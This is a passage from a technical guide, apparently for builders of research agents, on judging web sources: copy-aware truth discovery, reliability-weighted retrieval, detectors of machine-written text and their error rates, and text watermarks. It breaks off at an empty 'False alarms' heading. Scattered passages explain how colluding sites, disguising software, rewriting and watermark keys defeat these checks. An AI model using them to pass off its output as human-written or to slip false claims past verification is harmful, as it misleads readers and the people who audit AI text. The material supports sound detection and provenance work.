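If an agent can't see where pages got their information, it may be able to infer this from the pages themselves. Research on truth discovery, which began well before language models, tries to estimate from conflicting data which claims are true and which sources are accurate. Yin, Han and Yu (2008), in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, set out the problem and a method called TruthFinder. One of their test cases was online bookshops that listed different authors for the same book. In outline, the method works as follows:

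1. Give every site the same starting level of trust.
2. For each claim, calculate the chance that at least one of the sites making it is right. If three sites each have a trust of 0.8, this is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.
3. Set each site's trust to the average confidence in the claims it makes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A site that is often right gains trust, and its claims then count for more when sites disagree. But step 2 treats the sites as independent. If three sites copied one mistake, the method rates the mistake as almost certainly true and then raises the trust scores of all three. TruthFinder uses a damping factor to lower confidence to allow for copying, but it applies the same factor to every site, whether or not the site copied. If most sites on a subject draw on one language model, they will confirm each other's errors, and the few sites that got the facts right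 will lose trust for disagreeing.

In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tried to detect copying between sources. In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 has an extra error.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
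|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all correct) | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 (copies 3) | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 (copies 3) | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

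A simple majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share mistakes, which is the clue to the copying. Accurate sources will agree whether or not they copy, because each question has only one true answer. But a question has many possible false answers, so two independent sources will seldom pick the same one.

To put this in numbers, let e be the chance that a source working independently is wrong about an item, n the number of possible wrong answers, all equally likely, and s the share of its items that a copier copies. Then:

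- Two independent sources give the same true answer with probability (1 − e)², and the same false answer with probability e²/n.
- If one copies from the other, the probabilities are s(1 − e) + (1 − s)(1 − e)² and se + (1 − s)e²/n.

Dong and colleagues set e = 0.2, n = 100 and s = 0.8 in their main test. With these values, a shared true answer is 1.2 times as likely if one source copies from the other as it is if they are independent, and a shared false answer is 400 times as likely. One shared false answer is about as strong a sign of copying as 33 shared true answers. Each item on which the sources differ divides the odds of copying by 5. If the prior chance of copying is 20%, one shared false answer raises it to 99%, while ten shared true answers raise it only to 61%.

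The method then reduces the votes of likely copiers. Suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80% of their items. The first source counts as a full vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46. Together they have 2.14 votes instead of 3.

The program starts with no information about which answers are mistakes, so it works in rounds. It estimates which sources copy, holds the discounted vote, uses the winning answers to revise its estimates of how accurate each source is and which sources copy, and votes again. It has to discount copies from the first round, because otherwise the copied mistakes win the vote and are then treated as true answers that the sources share. In the example, discounting copies is enough to correct Dewitt and Halevy. Correcting Carey also requires an estimate that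 source 1 is more accurate than the rest, which the program reaches by the fourth round.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, checking the author lists it chose against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books. Weighting the shops by accuracy alone gave 79%, discounting copies alone gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. Also treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised the figure to 89%, compared with 83% for TruthFinder. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without discounting copies did worse than a simple vote, because the most widely copied sources looked the most accurate.

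They also tested the method against deliberate falsification by adding colluding sources to a simulated set of 25 ordinary ones. When the colluders copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't overturn one true value. When they copied only half their data and filled in the rest at random, so that they looked independent, six were enough to overturn it. Four were enough if they copied 80% of their data from a source that was accurate about everything except the one false value. Falsifying five values this way took more than 700 colluders. The method is good at catching crude copying, but a publisher with a few otherwise accurate sites can still get one false claim through.

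Many sites drawing on one language model would look to this method much like many sites copying from a hidden source, and the method can detect that, provided it recognises the shared answers as mistakes. For machine-written pages there are three obstacles:

- If most of the sites give the model's mistake, it wins the vote. The program then counts it as a shared truth, with a factor of 1.2 instead of 400.
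- The calculation needs many items that both sources cover. Among the 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 pairs had at least ten books in common. An agent that has read six pages about road deaths may have only one or two figures to compare.
- Wrong answers aren't equally likely. If two models that are both wrong give the same answer 42% of the time, as on one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues analysed, a shared mistake is only about 10 times as likely under copying as without it.

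An agent that looks only for copying might rightly conclude that neither of two pages copied the other and then count them as two sources, although their agreement is still poor evidence.

Google researchers later applied truth discovery to the whole web. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) proposed scoring a site by the share of its factual statements that are correct, rather than by the usual outside signals such as how many other pages link to it. The software that extracts these statements also makes mistakes, so the method estimates whether an error came from the site or from the extraction. They scored 119 million pages using 2.8 billion extracted facts.

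Nobody can check billions of facts by hand, so the method infers together which facts are correct and which sites are accurate. A widely shared model error can distort this inference, just as it can distort the vote among bookshops. Even if the method judged every fact correctly, a publisher could use a language model to fill a site with thousands of correct but trivial facts, earn a high score, and then add the one claim it wants people to believe. The insurer's site would probably score well because of its road-death table, but that score would be no evidence for its claim that its customers have fewer accidents.

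### Reliability-aware retrieval

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought truth discovery to systems in which a language model answers from retrieved text. Their method, RA-RAG, first estimates how reliable each source is:

1. Write a set of factual questions and give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, search each source separately and have the model answer from that source alone, or reply that it doesn't know.
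3. Discard answers that don't follow from the retrieved text, group answers that mean the same thing, and take a weighted vote.
4. Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that matched the winners, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer.
5. Change each source's weight to Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

With nine sources, a source that matches the winning answer 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches it a ninth of the time gets 0. When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them.

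Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources, some right 90% of the time and the others 10%. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on one dataset using Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

| Method | 1 bad source of 9 | 3 bad | 5 bad | 7 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61% | 50% | 41% | 29% |
| Equal vote | 74% | 69% | 56% | 33% |
| RA-RAG | 74% | 72% | 67% | 56% |
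| Vote weighted by true reliability | 75% | 72% | 67% | 56% |

RA-RAG does almost as well as a system given the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources are bad. This is because each bad source in the test chose its wrong answer separately and at random from nine options, so the bad sources rarely agreed, while the good sources agreed on the truth. RA-RAG therefore only needs the good sources to be the largest group that agrees, even if they are a minority. If the seven bad sources had all taken their answers from one language model, they would usually have outvoted the two good ones. The method would then have given the bad sources high weights and the good ones low weights, and done worse than an equal vote.

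In a test on real claims, the method used Google News results to estimate the reliability of two politicians and of an account on X that posts breaking news. It scored the politicians 0.18 and 0.54, compared with 0.17 and 0.61 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the account 0.66, compared with 0.74 from manual checks. The estimates are good, but fact-checkers had already covered many of the claims, so the search results often contained the answer. The method did worst on the breaking news, where there was less to compare, and Hwang and colleagues expect it to struggle on specialised subjects for the same reason. On those subjects, a few machine-written pages could also make up most of what an agent finds.

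Sources in RA-RAG can also appear to agree because one model reads them all and may supply the same answer itself each time. When the retrieved text was irrelevant, the model answered "I don't know" only 51% of the time and otherwise tended to answer from memory. Discarding answers that the text didn't support raised that figure to 91%. A research agent faces the same risk when its subagents all run on the same model and report that separate pages confirm a claim.

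### Ranking pages by type of source

A simpler approach is to decide in advance how much to trust each type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a fixed number chosen for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

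In a test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, which may be chance with so few queries, and it doubled on two of the ten. The test was also about as favourable to the method as possible, because every misleading document carried one of two low-trust labels, AI-generated or user-generated.

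This method relies on publishers to label their pages honestly, though it doesn't need an honest majority because it never compares what pages contain. A publisher who labels a misleading page as a government document triples its score, from 0.30 to 0.90. The scale also slightly penalises honest labelling, because a page labelled as AI-generated scores lower than the same page with no label. The insurer's accurate summary, at 0.30, would rank below the campaigner's inaccurate blog post, at 0.50, if both matched the query equally well.

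The method also scores each page separately, so it can't detect when several pages repeat the same thing. If five news sites rewrite one press release, all five can take the top places, and the agent will see five trusted sources agreeing.

### Counting origins instead of pages

An agent that has read only a few pages can't run a truth-discovery program on them, but it can use the same reasoning. For each important claim, it can note where each page says the information came from, follow any link, and count all the pages that lead back to the same place as one source. Pages that give no source and look machine-written are also best counted together as one source, because they may all reflect what language models tend to say.

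Shared mistakes and oddities are the best evidence that pages have a common origin. If two pages give the number of deaths as 1,642 and the ministry's table has 1,624, the pages almost certainly share an origin. The agent can take the figure from the table, but it should not count the pages as two sources on why deaths fell. If both pages give the correct figure, the agent learns little about whether they are connected.

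Agreement among copies can still confirm what their source says. If five sites each took the figure from the ministry's table and all show 1,624, that is strong evidence that the table contains 1,624, but no evidence that the ministry counted correctly. To check the count, the agent needs data that someone collected in another way, such as hospital records of people who died after road accidents. One page of such data would be more useful for checking the count than any number of further pages repeating the table.

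## What detectors of machine-written text can and cannot show

An agent that has opened the insurer's page often has to judge who wrote it from the text alone. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on English text that a model wrote from scratch, at least in passages of a few hundred words. They do much worse when a model has rewritten a person's draft or imitated a particular writer. Some free detectors also often flag ordinary human-written web pages as machine-written.

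### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a program can go through a finished text and calculate how surprising each word was. The average is the text's log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log P(wordᵢ | the words before it)

where L is the number of words. Models mostly choose words that other models also rate as likely, so machine-written text tends to score low.

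Perplexity alone is unreliable, because an unusual subject also raises it. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4 writing a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words seldom occur together, so the text has a high perplexity even though a model wrote it. The method in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions along the text are to a second model. With made-up numbers, an ordinary machine-written text might score 2.4/3.0 = 0.8 and the capybara text 4.0/5.0 = 0.8, because the odd subject raises both figures. A person writing on an ordinary subject might score 3.0/3.0 = 1. Binoculars flags texts that score below a threshold, and it needs no training on labelled examples.

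The other main kind is the trained classifier, such as the commercial detector Pangram. Thai and colleagues, three of whom work at Pangram Labs, built EditLens, whose released version is known as Open Pangram. They trained it as follows:

1. Collect human-written reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before 2022.
2. Have a model write a counterpart to each one, so that the two differ in authorship more than in subject.
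3. Have models edit the human texts using a few hundred different instructions, and measure how far each edit moved the text from the original.
4. Train a language model to predict that distance from the edited text alone.

The result is a score from 0 (human) to 1 (fully generated), which two cut-offs divide into three labels: human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The best version labelled 90% of texts correctly, compared with 73% for the Pangram detector available then and 49% for Binoculars, though both of those were designed to separate only two classes.

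A trained classifier can learn habits of wording that summary statistics miss. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, a pattern that none of their 14 statistical measures captured. But a classifier can lose accuracy on material unlike its training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the EditLens score for sorting texts into the three classes fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, and to 0.85 on text from a model left out of its training data.

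An agent may no longer need a separate detector, because the model it runs on can recognize machine-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and asked who wrote its prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. In a larger test on 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a detector from Pangram Labs, where one of the paper's authors works, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, so an agent could afford to check every page it opens.

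Models asked to detect machine-written text sometimes rely on clues that a publisher controls. Claude Opus 5.5 occasionally argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022. When it made this argument about human drafts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. But dates seldom decided the verdict. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt.

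### A limit on every detector

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would fail once models wrote enough like people. Their argument concerns the area under a detector's ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area beneath it is the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, set out the limit:

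AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human-written text is in the set and the probability that a machine-written one is. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. Averaging that limit, capped at 1, over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the highest possible AUROC, 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. With TV = 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875, and a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of machine-written ones. With TV = 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595.

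The theorem is correct, but it does not give the size of TV. Test results set a minimum. If a detector catches 97% of machine-written texts and flags 0.01% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.97 for those kinds of text. So on the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, current models are still far from writing like people. TV may be much smaller when a model imitates a person or lightly edits a person's draft.

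Chakraborty and colleagues reply that an investigator often has more than one text. If n independent texts all come from the same kind of author, the distance between the human and machine collections approaches its maximum of 1 exponentially as n grows. The number of texts needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving TV quadruples the number. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% with one text to 97% with two. The models they tested are now old, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the model.

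Extra texts help a detector less if they resemble one another. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their formula to dependent texts and show that more texts are needed the more strongly they depend on one another. Ten pages built from one template may therefore help little more than one. An agent with one short page from an anonymous site has no further text to collect.

### Judging a whole site

Most sites have many pages, and even a mediocre detector can classify a site accurately when an agent combines its results across pages. Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine-written pages and 10% of human-written ones, and an agent samples 15 pages from a site and calls the site machine-written if at least five are flagged. If each site is wholly machine-written or wholly human-written, and the detector's errors on different pages are independent, this rule catches 99% of machine-written sites and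 wrongly flags 1.3% of human-written ones.

*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) describes a system that classifies whole websites as human-written or machine-written. It samples at least 15 pages per site, discards those that are mostly lists, links or repeated text, and scores the rest with the Binoculars detector. A second program then classifies the site from the spread of its scores. The test data were 60 human-written company and personal sites and 60 counterparts generated with AI website builders. The system made no errors when trained on the company sites and tested on the personal ones, or the other way round, even though the scores of many individual human and machine pages overlapped.

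In a harder test, the system misclassified 16 (1.2%) of 1,315 real sites that a web archive had crawled only before ChatGPT's launch. Many recent sites fell between the two groups, probably because they contain both human-written and machine-written pages. If a newspaper published staff reporting next to automatic weather summaries, a verdict on the whole newspaper would be a poor guide to any one article.

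The method also needs a lot of suitable text. Of 17,036 sites that He and colleagues found through a search engine, only 10,232 yielded 15 usable pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a fuller account of the work, claims to be reliable only for sites with plenty of text beyond boilerplate. Fifteen extra pages are a lot to read for an agent that wants one figure from the insurer, but a builder could classify frequently used sites in advance and store the results.

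### Error rates on ordinary text

Early tests are a poor guide to current detectors. RAID, a large 2024 benchmark that researchers still use, consists mostly of text from 2023 models. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that the May 2026 version of the detector Pangram has a lower false positive rate on such writing than earlier versions. This doesn't show that the many other detectors people still use are free of the bias.

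In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open one trained on text from GPT-2 (released in 2019). They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and CVs, and had each of four models write a matching set. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model and genre. GPTZero's ranged from 0.96 to 1. The open detector's ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so in several genres it tended to rank human text as more machine-like than machine text. Jabarian and Imas recommend that users decide how many false accusations they can tolerate and set the threshold to match. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more machine-written text.

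Other tests of commercial detectors have had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models. A test of that size can't distinguish an excellent detector from a good one, because a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 200.

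Visokay and colleagues offer better evidence for an agent, because they measured false positives on real web pages. They set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human text on a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests it was reacting to page templates rather than the writing. This clustering also undermines the 15-page calculation above, because a template that triggers one false flag may trigger all fifteen.

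The commercial Pangram 4 did far better, flagging 2 of 20,100 pages (0.01%) from the same period. Its developers report a similar rate, 0.004%, in the *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). Because the open and commercial versions perform so differently, a flag is poor evidence unless the agent also records which detector produced it.

All the detectors missed more machine-written text in other languages than in English. On a multilingual benchmark, Binoculars caught 15% of the machine-written texts that weren't in English, Open Pangram caught 36%, and Pangram 4 caught 71%. The benchmark used texts from 2023 models and left out major languages such as French, Spanish and Japanese, so the figures for today's web could be quite different. For now, when a detector doesn't flag a Russian or German page, an agent has only weak evidence that a person wrote it.

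Two detectors can be better than one if they make different mistakes. Open Pangram and Binoculars flagged the same page in only 0.3% of the 1.77 million pre-2022 pages in English or partly in English, about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Two versions of Pangram are less useful together. On the RAID benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-written texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. When the open version finds nothing, the commercial one is therefore more likely to miss machine-written text than its overall accuracy suggests.

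### Edited, rewritten and short text

The most important errors detectors make on current models' output are misses, in which they label machine-written text as human. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages and two sets of 297 machine-written ones, all about 500 words long. The models wrote one set from only a short request and the other in imitation of a particular author's style.

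| Detector | Human passages flagged | Ordinary AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Detectors miss more when a model has rewritten a person's text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts and on abstracts that various models had rewritten. Pangram flagged one of the human abstracts. The share of rewritten abstracts it labelled fully human ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. This share also depended strongly on which model version did the rewriting, so a detector's measured accuracy can go out of date when a new model appears.

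Light editing is harder still to detect. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes these detection rates for two detectors:

| What a model did to the human text | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Minor polish | 13% | 6% |
| Major polish | 65% | 18% |
| Rewrite (a different dataset) | 76% | 1% |

Binoculars does badly here partly because it was built to find text that a model generated in full. For an agent checking facts, failing to detect rewritten text matters far more than failing to detect polished text.

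Software that disguises machine-written text also reduces detection, but developers can recover some of the loss by training detectors on disguised text. *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs*, a forum post, reproduces results in which such software cut GPTZero's detection rate from 96% to 35% and Binoculars' from 94% to 30%. An ordinary version of Pangram fell from 100% to 73%, while a version trained on disguised text fell only to 94%. Jabarian and Imas expect the contest between detectors and disguising software to continue, and they recommend regular independent audits. An agent's builder would also need to retest a detector after each major model release.

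Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for passages under 50 words, though Pangram did surprisingly well. In the *SnapJudge* tests, length affected Pangram 4's detection rate much more than it affected the rates of the paper's own detectors, which still caught over 80% of machine-written passages under 100 words. Search snippets may be only a sentence or two long, so an agent that writes its report from them has to open the page to get enough text to test whether a machine wrote it.

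Detectors cannot reliably judge some of the material that research agents often read. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's own documentation excludes AI translations and reference lists, and warns of errors when software extracts text from PDFs.

### From a flag to a probability

A flag multiplies the odds that a page is machine-written by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. This likelihood ratio is 95 for a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose 27.5% of pages are machine-written, which is roughly what Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web's least-linked sites, counting AI-edited pages. A flag then raises the odds from 0.275/0.725 = 0.38 to 36, a probability of 97%. If only 1% of pages are machine-written, a flag raises the odds from 1/99 to 0.96, a probability of 49%.

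The table repeats the calculation with measured error rates. For Open Pangram, it combines sensitivity on RAID with false positive rates on real web pages. The row for rewritten abstracts is calculated as if every machine-written page were a rewrite of that kind.

| Detector and text | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged, base rate 27.5% | Flagged, base rate 1% | Not flagged, base rate 27.5% |
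|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 97% | 49% | 2% |
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 72% | 4.5% | 86% | 14% | 10% |
| Open Pangram, bilingual pages | 72% | 28.5% | 49% | 2% | 13% |
| Pangram 4.1, fully AI-generated text | 97% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99% | 1% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, rewritten health abstracts | 55% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 97% | 15% |

A flag from the best commercial detectors is strong evidence that a page is machine-written, even where such pages are rare, but the lack of a flag is weaker evidence that a person wrote it. In the last row, a page that passes still has a 15% chance of being machine-written, down from 27.5% before the test.

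These figures apply to one verdict on one page. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly labeled few essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. The rate was higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had submitted several essays and any of them could trigger a flag. Similarly, an agent that checks 30 human-written pages using a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 26% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

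### What an agent can infer from a flag

A flag from a good detector shows that a model probably supplied much of the wording, but not whether anyone reviewed the text. Even the source of the wording can be hard to settle in a single case. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues report that the author denied using AI and that the review was still unfinished when they wrote.

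Knowing who supplied the content would often be more useful. Desai and colleagues also asked models who had come up with a document's ideas (its claims, events and organisation). Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time overall. The difficult case was a person writing up a model's ideas in their own words. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of these texts, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. These texts were stories, and nobody yet knows whether the skill carries over to web pages of facts and figures. If it does, an agent could tell whether an insurer's employee had a model tidy up their notes or asked it what had happened to road deaths.

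Detection can also help an agent a little in judging whether pages are independent. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could name the company whose model had written a text 98% of the time when the company was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but at most 35% of the time for the eight other companies. If five pages about road deaths all appear to come from one company's models, the agent has a reason to suspect that they share errors, though models from different companies share errors too.

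Detectors of this kind don't test whether a claim is true. If the insurer's page gave the number of deaths as 1,642 instead of 1,624, its score would barely change. The agent should record a flag as a fact about the page's wording, along with the detector's name and version. It should check the figure against the ministry's table whether or not the detector flagged the page.

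## Watermarks, signed credentials and disclosure labels

Detectors infer authorship from a text's wording, but AI companies and publishers can also leave evidence of it on purpose. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model adds to text as it writes, which a matching test can detect later. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of who made or changed a file and how. A disclosure label is a plain statement that AI produced the content. Several large companies began to watermark text in 2026, when European law started to require it. But they let few outsiders run the tests, so an agent usually can't check the insurer's page for a watermark. If it could, finding one would be good evidence that AI wrote the text, though it would learn very little about who wrote the text if the test found nothing.

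### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that later ones build on. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. The scheme adds a few steps to this:

1. A key and the previous token together set a random number generator.
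2. The generator puts a share g of the vocabulary on a "green list".
3. The model adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model chooses a token as usual, and the process repeats with a new green list.

The bonus has a large effect only where more than one token is likely. Suppose "fell" and "dropped" are equally likely after "road deaths", and only "dropped" is green. A bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, raises the chance of "dropped" from 50% to 88%. But if the model is copying a number from the ministry's table and gives the right token a 99.9% chance, it still picks that token more than 99% of the time even if the token isn't green. The figures that an agent most needs to check therefore carry very little of the watermark.

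Anyone with the key can rebuild the green lists for a finished text and count how often the writer chose from them:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and gT is the number of green tokens that unmarked text would contain on average. z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds gT. With T = 200, g = 0.25 and G = 80, unmarked text would have about 50 green tokens and z is 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. This assumes that each token is independent of the others. A person who repeats a phrase that happens to be green would score too high, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

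In a trial of the scheme on 200-token news-like passages, with half the vocabulary on the green list, watermarked passages had about 160 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected without a watermark. The detection test caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages. Most of those it missed were predictable text, typically human-written text that the model had reproduced from memory.

Unmarked text on the same page makes a watermark harder to detect. If the 200 marked tokens above appear on a page with 200 tokens that a person wrote, T becomes 400, G becomes about 80 + 50 = 130, and z falls to 30/√75, or about 3.5. The page passes as unmarked even though half of it is watermarked. An agent with access to a test should run it on the article alone, without menus, quotations or readers' comments.

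### Tournament sampling and textGrain

The green list changes the model's choices slightly. Newer methods can leave the model's probabilities unchanged and change only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. Players wouldn't notice a difference, but someone who knew the digits and saw every move could work out that the rolls came from pi.

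*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text does this with a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its own probabilities, so a likely token can enter more than once. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom score for each candidate. The tournament compares candidates in pairs and advances the higher-scoring one until one token is left. A detector with the same key recomputes the scores, which are higher on average in marked text than in ordinary text.

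A simplified tournament with one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1 shows where the signal comes from. Unmarked text averages 0.5. If the model is evenly split between two words, the winners average 0.625. If it gives one of them a 90% chance, both candidates are usually the same word and the average is only 0.545. If the model is certain, the average stays at 0.5. More rounds strengthen the signal except when the model is certain, because then every candidate is the same word.

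SynthID-Text has two modes. According to Nature Asia, the "distortionary" mode makes the watermark stronger but reduces quality somewhat, while the other preserves quality. Google tested the quality-preserving mode on live Gemini traffic. Its comparison, published in 2024, covered nearly 20 million responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the comparison itself and released only totals, and that the method guarantees equal quality in this mode anyway. The trial also didn't measure how well a detector finds the watermark on a web page.

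Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text, a simple detector caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did barely better than guessing on code, partly because 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Longer passages are much easier to detect. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) caught practically every marked passage of 1,000 tokens with SynthID-Text's more sophisticated trained detector.

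OpenAI's method, textGrain, combines ideas from the green list with an approach that keeps the model's probabilities unbiased. A fixed key makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that textGrain limits this with an explicit budget that trades the strength of the mark against variety in the output. This also makes the mark harder to detect. OpenAI's own results, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), are still better than those for the public SynthID-Text. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words.

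### Which text carries a mark and who can test for it

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed seven AI developers and found a working text watermark only at Google. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act changed this when it took effect on 2 August 2026. The current position of the three largest American developers is as follows:

| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can run the test |
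|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of the Claude models on a published list, worldwide, including through the API | Eligible organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible users in the EU; API output only if the customer switches the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Output of Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | The public detector covers images, video and audio |

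Publishers who generate pages in bulk are likely to use a model through its API, the interface that connects it to other companies' software. OpenAI's opt-in rule could therefore leave much of the web text from its models unmarked. Anthropic marks API output by default, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

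Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector to which anyone can upload an image, video or audio file, but it does not list text as an accepted input. An agent therefore has no public tool for testing a paragraph for any of the three companies' marks. Each company also uses its own key, so even an agent with special access would need a separate test for each one. The software engineer Sean Goedecke expects EU rules to eventually require developers to offer free detection to everyone in the EU, citing the second commitment in the law's accompanying code of practice.

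The secrecy has a technical reason, which is that anyone who holds the key to the green list can also work out which words to use to imitate the mark and which to change to remove it. Nemecek and colleagues mention schemes with a public key that lets anyone check a text without being able to forge the mark. They also object that companies withhold details that would not help anyone remove it, such as how strongly the watermark is applied and how often it is switched off. As a result, nobody outside the companies knows how accurate the deployed detectors are.

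### False alarms

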